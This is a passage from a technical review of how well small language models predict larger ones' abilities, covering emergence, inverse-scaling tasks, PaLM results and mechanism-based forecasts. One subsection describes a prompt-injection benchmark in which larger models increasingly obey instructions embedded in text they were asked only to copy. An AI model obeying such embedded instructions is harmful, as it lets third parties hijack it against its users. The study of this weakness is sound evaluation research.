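The paper's headline figure, an error of 0.05 per cent of the actual value, comes from the first row. On Emoji Movie, which asks models to name a film from a string of emoji, the question-by-question forecast was 19 per cent too high and did worse than the simpler method. The withheld model was also not much larger than the largest one used in the fit, with 1.6 times as many parameters and about 2.6 times the training compute. These results show that there is a usable signal well below the level that ordinary tests detect, but they do not show that it can support the developer's tenfold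 extrapolation.

The method doesn't work well on multiple-choice tasks, where lucky guesses hide small improvements. It also failed to produce a standard curve for eight tasks where models must learn unusual patterns from worked examples. On five of them, performance accelerated faster than the formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models never passed, even with 100,000 samples, so the shape of the curve was unclear.

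Hu, Liu and colleagues use the shape of the curve to compare two explanations. If a task requires several steps, and success on each follows the standard formula, progress on the whole task should slow with scale because the slowest-improving step eventually limits it. They saw progress accelerate instead. This can happen if a model has several internal circuits that could each solve the task, because a circuit that starts out weaker but improves faster can eventually overtake the others. A curve based on two circuits fitted the results better than the standard formula.

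That is weak support for the explanation, because the two-circuit curve also has more constants to adjust. The researchers did not look for the circuits inside the models or use the curve to predict a withheld model's score, and they describe their own validation as superficial. Still, any trend baseline could fail in the way they describe, because the scores of small models may reflect one circuit while another, still too weak to affect those scores, determines what the larger model does.

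Snell and colleagues instead use finetuning to make the jump happen in weaker models. They worked with checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models, which have 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and tested them on MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CommonsenseQA and CoLA (judgements of grammar). Finetuned models showed the same flat start and later rise as models that only saw a few examples in the prompt, but they began to improve at a higher loss. More finetuning data moved the threshold further towards weaker models. The researchers describe performance with

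performance = B + A × max(E(D) − L, 0)

E(D) = k (log D)^α + C

where L is the model's loss before finetuning, D is the number of finetuning examples, and the remaining letters are fitted constants. Performance stays at B until the loss falls below the threshold E(D), then rises in a straight line. To forecast where the jump will happen without finetuning, they extend the second formula down to the few examples that fit in a prompt.

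Their best estimates of the threshold were within 0.1 of the true loss on all four tasks, and often much closer. In some cases the researchers could tell whether models with up to four times as much compute would have passed the threshold. For the developer's models, 0.1 is a large error, since the losses predicted by the loss law for the 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP models differ by only 0.11. The method predicts where improvement starts, but the researchers did not design it to forecast how high the score will go afterwards.

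An administrator who allows this approach must provide the small models' weights and a few hundred solved examples of the task. The hinted scaling laws of van Adrichem and colleagues also need solved examples, but no finetuning. Finetuning may also help explain a jump. If a few hundred examples produce the ability, the small model probably already had most of what the task requires, and its training text probably contained few examples of the task.

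### When training runs split into successes and failures

All these methods assume that a model's size and training data determine its score, apart from noise. Zhao and colleagues show that this assumption can be badly wrong. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size, they trained 200 models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not.

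Anyone who had trained one model per size could have seen either a smooth trend or a sudden jump, depending on the random seeds. The most common score rose abruptly at a certain size, but the average score and the share of successful runs changed gradually around it. The first successes appeared suddenly, when models reached three layers or two attention heads (the parts that relate tokens to each other) per layer, well before success became typical. Zhao and colleagues think this threshold marks the minimum capacity needed for the task.

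The researchers still found two groups when they replaced exact match with a continuous score, the largest loss on any token of the right answer, so the split was not just an effect of the metric.

Training hundreds of large language models would be far too expensive, so the researchers approximated it with 80 versions of a Qwen2.5 model with 500 million parameters. They randomly reset the final attention layer and output layer in each version, then trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10 per cent of the mixture, some versions scored near zero because they did not give valid multiple-choice answers, while the others scored 25 per cent or more. The split also appeared in the loss on the MMLU answers, but not in the training loss. All versions of a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the same mixture scored around or above the guessing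 level.

It's still uncertain how often full training runs split between success and failure, because the addition models were tiny and the Qwen versions shared most of their original training. But if runs do split, flat scores from small models are weaker evidence of inability than they look. Suppose the chance of learning a task is 10, 30 and 50 per cent at three sizes, and the forecaster sees one run of each. All three will fail 31.5 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5), even though half of all runs at the largest size would succeed.

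The forecast should then be a distribution. If 70 per cent of runs at 10^23 FLOP would score 90 and the rest would score 10, the average would be 66, but no run would score near that. Zhao and colleagues recommend predicting both the chance of success and the performance of a successful run.

A single withheld model is also weak evidence about such a forecast. Suppose one forecaster gives success a probability of 70 per cent and another 30 per cent. A success multiplies the odds in favour of the first forecaster by only 2.3. Four successes in five runs with different seeds would multiply them by nearly 13. An administrator who can't afford five runs of the largest model may learn more by withholding a smaller one and training it several times.

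### What is left to explain

The administrator should check what kind of jump a task is likely to produce before using it to test explanations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, recommends replacing exact-match scoring with a continuous score where possible, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, removing worked examples, and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump. The administrator can do all of this using only the small models. Training some of them with several seeds would also show whether a flat line or a jump was due to chance in one run.

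If the smoother score already rises steadily among the small models, a forecaster can predict the jump by fitting a curve to that score and converting the result back to the original metric. This takes some skill, but it doesn't require any idea of what the larger model will do differently. The administrator should therefore include this procedure among the trend baselines.

If the smoother scores are flat too, a forecaster can form a hypothesis about what the small models lack. Multiple-choice questions may be an example. Zhao and colleagues attribute the jump on MMLU to models learning the answer format, and the ladder models described earlier scored near chance when they had to reply with a letter. Suppose the developer's models score 30, 36 and 43 per cent when the administrator compares the probabilities of the options' full text, but each scores 25 per cent when it must reply with a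 letter. A forecaster might suggest that the models know many of the answers but have not learned the format. If so, a larger model that learns the format should jump to roughly its full-text score, perhaps 50 per cent, whereas a curve fitted only to the letter scores would stay at 25.

Before the large run, the forecaster can check part of this by finetuning the small models to answer with letters, using questions on unrelated subjects. If the 10^22 FLOP model then scores about 43 per cent with letters, its earlier low score was probably due to the format. If it stays at 25 per cent, the forecaster has reason to doubt the hypothesis. Neither result settles whether the 10^23 FLOP model will learn the format without such finetuning, so the forecaster still has to give a probability for that.

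## Trends that reverse: the Inverse Scaling Prize and its sequel

On some tasks, small models show a clear pattern of inverse scaling, in which performance falls as models grow. A curve fitted to their scores predicts further decline, but a still larger model does better. Many of the well-studied cases come from the Inverse Scaling Prize contest, whose results McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling*.

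### A contest judged on private models

Entrants submitted at least 300 test questions, an argument that the task was important, an explanation of why they expected larger models to do worse, and a plot of scores from GPT-3 models, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The organisers then ran the questions on private models, which were DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla and unreleased models from Anthropic. To win, a task had to show inverse scaling on some public and some private models. Contractors also answered a sample of questions from each winning task, and agreed with the official answers at least 98 per cent of the time. Without that check, an entrant could have produced inverse scaling by marking wrong answers as right. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won.

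The prize is probably the closest anyone has come to a prediction evaluation in which outsiders make a claim about models they cannot run and someone else checks it. But the private models were hardly larger than the ones the entrants had used. Chinchilla took about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train, only 1.7 times as much as the largest GPT-3 model (3.1 × 10^23). The contest therefore tested whether a trend carries over to models with different data and training recipes, which it did for most winning tasks. It barely tested whether the trend continues at larger scale.

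Entrants also predicted only the direction of a trend. Those who entered the first round received their results on the private models and could revise their tasks for the second, so they had already seen some of the withheld evidence. The figure of 11 out of 99 is not a success rate for predictions, because reviewers also judged importance and novelty.

### Four explanations for a falling score

McKenzie and colleagues sort the winning tasks by four proposed causes. One is a strong prior, meaning that the model has learned something so well that it repeats it despite instructions to do otherwise. In the Memo Trap task, the prompt is an instruction to write a quote ending in "heavy", followed by the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models are more likely to finish with "fonder". Carlini and colleagues had independently found that a model ten times larger memorises roughly 19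 per cent more of its training data, which supports this explanation.

Another possible cause is unwanted imitation of mistakes in the training text. The Modus Tollens task asks whether an argument like this is valid: if John has a pet, he has a dog; John has no dog; therefore John has no pet. It is valid, but people often get such arguments wrong, and a model that imitates people better may make the same mistake. Most of the model series dropped from near 100 per cent accuracy to near zero as the models grew. This is weaker evidence of imitation than it looks, because the correct answer to every question is "yes", so a model that merely comes to prefer "no" would show the same drop without reasoning any differently.

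A distractor task is an easier task that resembles the intended one and leads to the wrong answer. In Sig Figs, for example, models must round numbers to a given number of significant figures. Rounding 93,786.33378597 to two significant figures gives 94,000, but the wrong option, 93,786.33, is the number rounded to two decimal places. Small models can't do either kind of rounding, so they guess. Somewhat larger models can round to decimal places, so they consistently choose the wrong option. Accuracy should rise again once models can round to significant figures. The developer's models that copied the pattern of the worked examples fit the same description.

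Finally, correct worked examples can suggest a wrong rule. Hindsight Neglect gives the model ten examples of bets, each with the correct answer to whether the person was right to take it. In all ten, the good bets happened to win and the bad ones lost. The model must then judge a bet that won despite a 94 per cent chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6 per cent chance of gaining 5. A model that has inferred that winning bets are good bets will approve of it, whereas a model too weak to notice the pattern will guess.

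### Eleven tasks on PaLM

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran all eleven tasks on four of Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, 4.5 times as much as Chinchilla. The researchers classed four tasks as still showing inverse scaling and six as U-shaped, meaning that performance fell and then rose as model size increased. On the remaining task, Repetitive Algebra, performance improved throughout.

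The table gives their scores on the ten tasks measured by accuracy. The last column gives a trend baseline for the largest model, found by fitting a straight line to the three smaller models' scores against the logarithm of compute and extending it.

| Task | Proposed cause | 1B (%) | 8B (%) | 62B (%) | 540B (%) | Line's forecast for 540B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction (repeat a sentence, errors included) | Strong prior | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | 67.4 |
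| Memo Trap | Strong prior | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | 21.5 |
| Redefine (use a symbol's new meaning) | Strong prior | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | 54.1 |
| Modus Tollens | Unwanted imitation | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | 7.9 |
| Pattern Match Suppression (break a repeating pattern) | Distractor | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| NeQA (answer questions with "not" inserted) | Distractor | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | 31.4 |
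| Sig Figs | Distractor | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | 26.2 |
| Into the Unknown (pick the fact that adds information) | Distractor | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 36.6 |
| Hindsight Neglect | Spurious examples | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | 30.8 |
| Repetitive Algebra (solve an equation after misleading examples) | Spurious examples | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | 52.5 |

Scores on Into the Unknown and Sig Figs followed almost identical trends up to 62 billion parameters, with both fitted lines falling by 3.9 points per tenfold increase in compute. For the larger model, the Into the Unknown line predicts 36.6 per cent, within 0.1 points of the actual score. This is partly luck, because the same line misses the 62-billion-parameter model by 4 points. The Sig Figs line predicts 26.2 per cent, but the larger model scored 59.9 per cent, an error of 34 points. Sig Figs has more than 20,000 questions,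 so sampling noise cannot explain the miss.

Forecasting accuracy from loss would not have helped much. The corrected loss law, although researchers fitted it to other models, suggests that loss falls by only about 0.045 between the two largest PaLM models. A straight line from loss to accuracy then gives 29.7 per cent accuracy on Sig Figs.

Across the ten tasks, extrapolating the line of accuracy against compute misses the withheld model's accuracy by an average of 25 points, while predicting no change from the 62-billion-parameter model misses by 18. On Hindsight Neglect, Modus Tollens and Resisting Correction, a forecaster could have done better by looking at the scores, because accuracy had already turned upwards by 62 billion parameters. On Sig Figs, NeQA and Memo Trap, accuracy was still falling at that size and rose only in the withheld model.

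Calling six tasks U-shaped overstates the recovery on four of them. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the larger PaLM models still did worse than small ones on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA, and the table shows the same for Modus Tollens. Accuracy rose above its starting point only on Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect. Conversely, Wei and colleagues class Prompt Injection, the task missing from the table, as inverse even though its loss fell from 2.2 to 1.7 between the last two models. An earlier version of their paper also missed one reversal because its lead author had swapped two tasks' scores for the 62-billion-parameter model. With four points per curve, a single point can determine the label, which is a good reason to grade forecasts of the score itself.

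These tasks won prizes because the largest models of the time did badly on them. Choosing tasks this way makes later improvement more likely, so they do not show how often declining trends reverse in general.

### GPT-4, and what changed besides scale

McKenzie and colleagues obtained results for two versions of GPT-4 on five tasks. One version had extra training on human feedback. Both were almost perfect on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra and did well on Into the Unknown. They also got some questions right on Pattern Match Suppression, a task on which nearly all other large models had scored zero. On Memo Trap both did worse than chance, and the version without the extra training did worse than every GPT-3 model. OpenAI reported that the trend on Hindsight Neglect also reversed, with GPT-4 scoring 100 per cent.

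A forecast of GPT-4's results based on PaLM's would therefore have been too pessimistic about Into the Unknown and too optimistic about Memo Trap. PaLM's performance on Into the Unknown showed no recovery, yet GPT-4 handled the task. GPT-4 failed Memo Trap, although PaLM's performance on it had turned slightly upwards.

These models differ from the ones in the contest in more than scale. Google trained PaLM on its own data, and outsiders cannot tell how GPT-4's training differed. Comparisons within PaLM isolate the effect of scale better, because the three largest models all trained on 780 billion tokens (the smallest trained on only 40 billion). The jump on Sig Figs between 62 and 540 billion parameters is good evidence that performance can recover in a larger model of the same family, but much weaker evidence that Gopher or Anthropic's models would have recovered at the same compute.

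### When improvement turns into decline

Performance on Prompt Injection follows an inverted U as training compute increases. The model must repeat or capitalise sentences while ignoring any instructions inside them, and it is scored by its loss on the correct continuation. In many of the model series, the loss falls until training compute reaches about 10^21 FLOP, then rises. Series whose smallest model already used close to that much compute show only the rise.

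McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the smallest models cannot copy sentences reliably, that models of about 10^21 FLOP can, and that larger ones start to obey the instructions in the text. Some of the models with additional training to follow instructions had the highest losses of all, which supports this explanation. If the developer's models had all used less than 10^21 FLOP, their scores would have improved steadily, and a fitted curve would have predicted further improvement. A forecaster might have expected the decline by considering that models better at following instructions might also follow the ones in the text they were copying.

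They think vulnerability to injected instructions is likely to keep getting worse with scale, unless developers train models to distinguish instructions from other text. PaLM's slight improvement at 540 billion parameters is weak evidence against that.

### Whether the explanations predicted anything

McKenzie and colleagues think performance could recover on tasks with distractors or spurious examples, because a more capable model can learn the harder task or infer the real one from the instructions. They find recovery harder to predict where the cause is strong priors or unwanted imitation. A larger model might learn when to follow the prompt over what it has memorised, or it might rely on memorised text even more.

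PaLM's results roughly fit this division. The largest model beat the smallest on three of the six tasks attributed to distractors or spurious examples, and on none of the five attributed to strong priors or imitation. GPT-4's success on Into the Unknown and failure on Memo Trap also fit, but its near-perfect score on Modus Tollens shows that a model can also stop imitating a mistake.

But nobody made these forecasts beforehand. McKenzie and colleagues already had the PaLM and GPT-4 results when they wrote this, and Wei and colleagues call their explanation speculative. The entrants had explained in advance why performance would decline, but they had not predicted the reversals.

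It is also unclear which explanation applies to which task. Wei and colleagues describe all eleven tasks as distractor tasks, including Memo Trap, where the distractor is reciting the saying. If they are right, performance should eventually recover as models grow, but if the cause is a strong prior, it may not. Someone who chose between the two explanations after seeing the results could account for both PaLM's small rise and GPT-4's failure.

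A forecaster who correctly labels a task as a distractor task still cannot tell at what model size the trend will reverse. Sig Figs and Into the Unknown are both distractor tasks with the same slope, yet PaLM's final scores on them were 23 points apart. The distractor explanation allows scores to fall, reach a low point and then rise, so almost any single result fits it until the forecaster specifies how large a model must be to do the intended task. McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody knows how to predict that size.

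Wei and colleagues ran one experiment that bears on whether large models fail because they are doing the wrong task. If they are, a worked example that distinguishes the right task from the wrong one should help. It helped the largest PaLM model on all four tasks that had still shown inverse scaling. On Into the Unknown, one example raised accuracy from 36.7 to 47.9 per cent, and an example with written-out reasoning raised it to 83.4 per cent. This supports the explanation only modestly, because worked examples help with most tasks whatever the reason for failure.

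The choice of example also affected scores. On Pattern Match Suppression, the largest model scored 24.4 per cent when each question came with a randomly chosen example, but 0.2 per cent when all questions shared one fixed example. Writing out its reasoning lowered the model's accuracy on Sig Figs from 72.8 to 32.5 per cent. An administrator should therefore fix the exact prompt, including any examples, before anyone makes a forecast.

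### Opposite trends inside one benchmark

A flat average can also hide reversals. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and five BIG-bench tasks where accuracy stays flat and then jumps. They grouped each task's questions by difficulty and measured performance as the correct answer's share of the probability a model gave to all the options. As models grew, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. The two trends roughly cancelled out below a certain scale, and the average jumped once both were rising.

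One of the hard MMLU questions asks where, according to the second law of thermodynamics, heat doesn't flow. Smaller models gave an average probability of 18 per cent to the right answer and 29 per cent to the option that would be right without the negation. Wu and Lo take this as a sign that distractors affect models on ordinary benchmarks too. They suggest that the results on easy questions are due to double descent, a known pattern in which errors on new data fall as a model gets larger, then rise, then fall again.

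Sorting the questions by difficulty may account for part of the pattern, because Wu and Lo measured difficulty using the same models that show the early trends, those below the take-off point. As models become more confident, the questions they happen to get wrong tend to fall into the hard group and those they get right into the easy group, which pushes the two curves apart. Sorting the questions with one set of models and plotting the scores of another would help show how much of the effect remains.

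Wu and Lo's forecasting method fits one polynomial to the hardest third of the questions and another to the easiest third, extends both, averages them and converts the result to accuracy. Fitted only to models below the take-off point, it predicted the jump on MMLU, while a logistic curve did not. But Wu and Lo located the take-off point by hand on a graph that included the larger models. They also chose the polynomials' degrees, two for hard questions and five for easy ones, to match shapes they had already seen. A fifth-degree polynomial has six constants, too many for a developer to estimate from three or four models.

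Still, a developer can sort the questions by difficulty without a large model. If one group is improving while the other declines, a flat average is unlikely to stay flat.

### Decline within a training run

Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, asked whether performance can also worsen as a single model trains. They tested eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. Their twelve tasks were ten from the prize and two versions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Performance clearly declined on five: both versions of TruthfulQA, Hindsight Neglect, Memo Trap and Pattern Match Suppression. Larger models declined faster on these five. On Resisting Correction, only the largest model declined, and only late in training, after being among the best.

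Each of the four proposed causes covers at least one task with a clear decline in performance and at least one without. That weakens the case for using the causes to forecast, though some of the other tasks may need larger models before the decline starts. In Anthropic's models, McKenzie and colleagues saw performance on Sig Figs and Into the Unknown decline during training only at large sizes. They also saw the largest model's performance on Resisting Correction change direction more than once during training, so performance may change direction again after a U-shaped curve.

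Checkpoints from the small models are worth giving to the forecaster, because three final scores don't show whether each model was still improving when its training ended.

### Claims about newer models

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, proposes a different cause, that large models get some questions wrong because they answer at too much length. Hakim found 115 questions, out of 1,485 from five standard benchmarks, on which small models did better than large ones, and then tested seven models on those 115 with instructions to be brief. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2 to 66.5 per cent, while the small models' fell by 3 points from 84.4. The large models overtook the small ones on the mathematics questions (GSM8K) and the science questions from MMLU.

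The result probably shows that wording matters, but it is poor evidence that verbosity caused the failures. Hakim selected questions that large models had failed, and the models were run so that the same prompt always produced the same answer. Almost any change of wording would therefore probably correct some of the failures. The brief multiple-choice prompt also asked for a letter, which the original did not, and the scoring program marked an answer wrong if it could not find one. This may not matter much, because a manual check found that the program read 98.5 per cent of a sample correctly.

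The evidence has other inconsistencies. BoolQ, the set of yes-or-no questions, is the only benchmark where responses were significantly longer on the 115 problems than on the others, but it is also the only one where brevity failed to narrow the gap. The paper also reports that 11 of its 31 models have at least 70 billion parameters, but it lists only four, all of them Llama models. A better test would choose the questions with one set of models, try the brief prompt on others, and include a reworded prompt that doesn't change response length.

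Larger models that handle images also sometimes do worse than smaller ones. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) compared 19 models from four families on each category of eight benchmarks. In 375 of 10,434 comparisons between two models in the same family, the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly. Chance will have produced some of these cases, and the researchers treat their significance tests as exploratory.

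The strongest cases are too large to dismiss. On a jigsaw task, a Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters scored 84 per cent and one with 32 billion scored 62. Two Molmo 2 models showed a similar drop, from 79 per cent at 4 billion parameters to 59 at 8 billion. But models in these families can differ in training data and in the component that processes images, so their curves don't isolate the effect of scale. When a family had at least one such case in a category, its curve for that category both rose and fell 87 per cent of the time. Noise explains some of these reversals too, but they are still a reason not to assume that a decline between two sizes will continue.

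There are few recent results on the prize tasks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine of them, varying how long each model reasoned before answering. Accuracy mostly stayed flat or improved with longer reasoning. This provides little evidence about the effect of training scale, because each model was compared only with itself. Newer models may also have trained on the questions, since the organisers published the winning datasets, so success on them would no longer show that scale had caused the recovery.

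## Forecasts drawn from a mechanism

The causes proposed for inverse scaling may suggest that a falling score will recover, but not at what model size. To get a number from an explanation, a forecaster needs a quantity to measure in small models and a reason to think that behaviour changes when that quantity reaches a certain value. Researchers have tried this for training failures, the order in which models learn skills, and memorised passages. Only the forecast of a training failure clearly came before the larger model's run.

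### Predicting that a training run will fail

Large training runs sometimes diverge, meaning that the loss climbs and does not recover. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, studied one cause, which lies in the attention layers. For each pair of tokens, such a layer computes a number called the attention logit:

z = q · k / √d

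Here q and k are vectors computed from the two tokens, and d is the number of entries in each. The layer then converts the logits into weights that add to one. If the logits grow very large, nearly all the weight falls on a single token, and training can fail. Other researchers had seen this problem in an image model with 22 billion parameters, and Wortsman and colleagues reproduced it in small language models by raising the learning rate.

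Researchers recorded the largest logit in the first attention layer after 2,000 training steps, for models of several sizes and at several learning rates. Every model whose largest logit exceeded 10,000 diverged. For each learning rate, they fitted a quadratic curve relating the largest logit to the number of parameters. At a learning rate of 0.01, the curve passed 10,000 at the next model size, 4.8 billion parameters. They then trained that model, and it diverged, with a largest logit close to the value on the curve.

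The quadratic is itself a trend line, but the researchers used the mechanism to choose which quantity to extrapolate and the threshold to interpret a high value. Since they had found the threshold by seeing which models failed, they tested it separately by forcing the largest logit to chosen values in a network with 10 million parameters. The loss worsened when the largest logit was around 1,000, and by 10,000 it was higher than in a version of the network with no attention or feed-forward layers. This suggests that large logits cause the damage and are not just a symptom of some other fault.

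The test was still modest, with one larger model and a yes-or-no outcome. Wortsman and colleagues also found that larger models diverge at lower learning rates. A forecaster who extended that trend might have predicted the same failure, though not the size of the logit, without measuring attention.

They used the same approach to look for less well-known problems. As models and learning rates grew, the gradients (the values the optimiser uses to decide how to change each parameter) shrank towards 10^−8, the default value of a constant that the optimiser adds when it scales each update. Gradients no larger than this constant produce updates that are too small. In a model with 4.8 billion parameters and a learning rate of 0.3, lowering the constant to 10^−15 improved the loss, while raising it to 10^−6 made training diverge.

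### Skills learned in order of frequency

Few abilities depend on one known number in the way that divergence seems to. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose a more general mechanism. In their theory, predicting text takes a great many separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and models learn the most often used ones first. The k-th quantum is useful with a probability p_k that falls as a power of its rank:

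p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

A model that has learned the first n quanta then has the loss

L_n − L_∞ ∝ n^−α

where L_∞ is the loss that remains after learning all of them. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, and α is the exponent with which loss falls as models grow. The loss curve is smooth because it averages over many small jumps.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. They measured an exponent of 0.083 for model size on six Pythia models, which implies that a model with ten times as many parameters should be able to learn skills about 12 times rarer (10^1.083). If models with 1 billion parameters can only just learn a skill that helps with one token in a million, models with 10 billion should learn one that helps with one in 12 million. The forecast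 is sensitive to the exponent, however. The corrected loss law, which allows for irreducible loss, has an exponent of 0.348 for model size, and with that value the larger model would learn skills 22 times rarer.

The theory has had only retrospective tests on language models. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and grouped them by the similarity of their gradients, assuming that similar gradients indicate the same skill. If the theory is right, group size should fall with rank at a slope of −1.08. They measured −1.24 and put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. On an artificial task with a true slope of −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1. A method with errors that large cannot distinguish −1.08 from the −1.35 that the corrected loss law implies.

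The artificial task was a better test because the researchers controlled how often each skill was needed. It had 500 subtasks, and in each one the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a string was odd or even. Networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, most of them fairly suddenly, as the theory predicts. But the theory also predicts that a subtask 100 times rarer needs 100 times as many training steps, and the fitted trend implies only about 42 times as many, so a forecaster who relied on the theory would have predicted rare skills too late. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps, and proposes an alternative "domino" model in which loss falls equally fast with steps and with parameters.

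Published scaling laws provide another check. If α is the exponent for parameters, the theory implies a smaller exponent for data, α/(α+1). Michaud and colleagues noted that the values from Hoffmann and colleagues, 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, were slightly closer to this relation than to equality, though they considered the evidence across studies too messy to settle the matter. The corrected exponents, 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data, are much closer to equality than to the theory's relation, which would put the exponent for data at 0.258.

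The forecaster's hardest step is identifying the skill beforehand. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that researchers have to discover quanta after training, that the quanta they find often do not correspond to interpretable skills, and that the theory treats skills as independent. Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on most individual tokens improves at several model sizes. Their explanation is that these tokens depend on several quanta, while tokens with a single sharp improvement depend on one. Unless researchers count a token's quanta in advance, the theory can fit either pattern.

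It does make a firmer prediction about repeated data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a version in which further passes over the same text add no new rare skills. A larger model trained on the same limited text should therefore eventually stop acquiring them, however many passes it makes.

### Skills that must work together

A model may be unable to do a task that needs several skills until it has learned the last of them. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained small image generators on simple shapes that varied in form, colour and size. The training images covered four of the eight possible combinations. The models first learned to produce the combinations that differed from the nearest training image in one property. Only after about 40 passes through the data could they produce the one that differed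 in two, a small blue triangle, and this ability appeared suddenly. They could already get its form and size right, so colour was the last skill they needed.

The researchers describe the process with a simple formula. If a model has probability p of learning each skill in any one step, and never forgets it, the probability that it has learned all n skills after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

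If p is 5 per cent, the model has a 64 per cent chance of having learned a single skill after 20 steps and a 17 per cent chance of having learned four. After 40 steps, the chances are 87 and 58 per cent.

The same reasoning can give a forecast for a larger model. Suppose a task needs three independent skills, and a developer's 10^22 FLOP model performs them correctly 90, 80 and 20 per cent of the time, so it should score about 14 per cent on the task. If separate trends put the three skills at 95, 88 and 60 per cent at 10^23 FLOP, the forecast is 50 per cent. A trend fitted to the task's own low scores would probably miss most of this gain. The result could also refute the forecaster's account of the task, because if the larger model scores 50 per cent while still failing at the third skill, it does not need that skill for the task.

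Okawa and colleagues observed this during training, in very small models of a fixed size, and formed their hypothesis from the results. They warn against applying it directly to large models, and compare their approach to research on mice. The pattern held only partly on photographs of faces. Finetuning can reveal a coming ability in small models, but they found that finetuning on the missing combinations did not separate two properties that the training images had left entangled. Some of the finetuning also overwrote what the model had already learned.

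Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, derive a forecast about combined skills from the loss law. They assume that each passage of text calls for a random set of skills, and that a model's mistakes on comprehension questions track its excess loss, the part above the irreducible loss. They prove that halving the excess loss gives pairs of skills the same performance guarantee that single skills had before, and that halving it again extends this guarantee to sets of four. Under the corrected loss law, the developer's 10^22 FLOP model has an excess loss of about 0.32. This would halve at about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, so the 10^23 FLOP model would not reach the first halving.

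These are minimum levels, so a model that combines skills sooner does not contradict the theory. If a model fell below them, at least one of the theory's assumptions would be wrong. Arora and Goyal acknowledge that they cannot predict how fast the loss falls on a particular kind of text, such as mathematics, and a forecast for a particular benchmark would depend on that rate.

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* attributes sudden jumps in performance to the structure of the training data. The researchers trained transformers on an artificial language whose rules determine which properties can go with which things (a man can walk but a telephone cannot). Once a model had learned the grammar and these constraints, several narrower tasks began to improve at about the same time. The researchers compare this to percolation, in which adding links to a network suddenly joins many small clusters into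 a large one. In a random network linking E things to K properties, this happens at roughly √(E × K) links. With four times as many properties, a model would therefore need to know roughly twice as many pairs of things and properties before the jump.

According to the paper, a model of this kind predicts how the jump moves when the language changes. Testing that prediction is more demanding than fitting one curve, but the experiments varied the amount of training data, not model size. The paper suggests finding what a group of suddenly improving tasks has in common, then building a test of that shared structure to predict when another training run will improve. An evaluator could try this across model sizes, preferably with tasks that all depend on the same structure. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024), which also models skills as a random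 network, finds that performance rises more smoothly on tasks that mix subtasks of different levels.

### Which passages a model will memorise

A developer may need to know whether a larger model will memorise a particular passage, such as one containing personal information. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested the rule that a larger model will memorise the passages a smaller one has memorised, and no others. They gave Pythia models the first 32 tokens of a passage from the training data and counted the passage as memorised if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly.

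The rule was scored on precision, the share of the predicted passages that the 12-billion-parameter model did memorise, and recall, the share of that model's memorised passages that the rule predicted. The table includes two checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter model itself, which were tested only on the earliest part of the training data.

| Model used to predict | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
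|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 95.6 | 19.7 |
| 410 million | 94.0 | 40.1 |
| 1.4 billion | 92.6 | 55.4 |
| 6.9 billion | 88.4 | 79.5 |
| 12 billion, after 16% of training | 91.8 | 50.0 |
| 12 billion, after 86% of training | 94.3 | 91.6 |

Larger models memorise most of what smaller ones did, but they also memorise much else. The 12-billion-parameter model memorised 1.62 per cent of all passages, or 1,620 in a sample of 100,000, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model would not have memorised about 720 of them. If the smaller model has not memorised a passage, the chance that the larger one has falls only from 1.62 to about 0.73 per cent. Overall accuracy would hide this weakness. Predicting that the larger model will memorise exactly what the smaller one did is right for about 99.2 per cent of passages, but predicting that it will memorise nothing is right for about 98.4 per cent.

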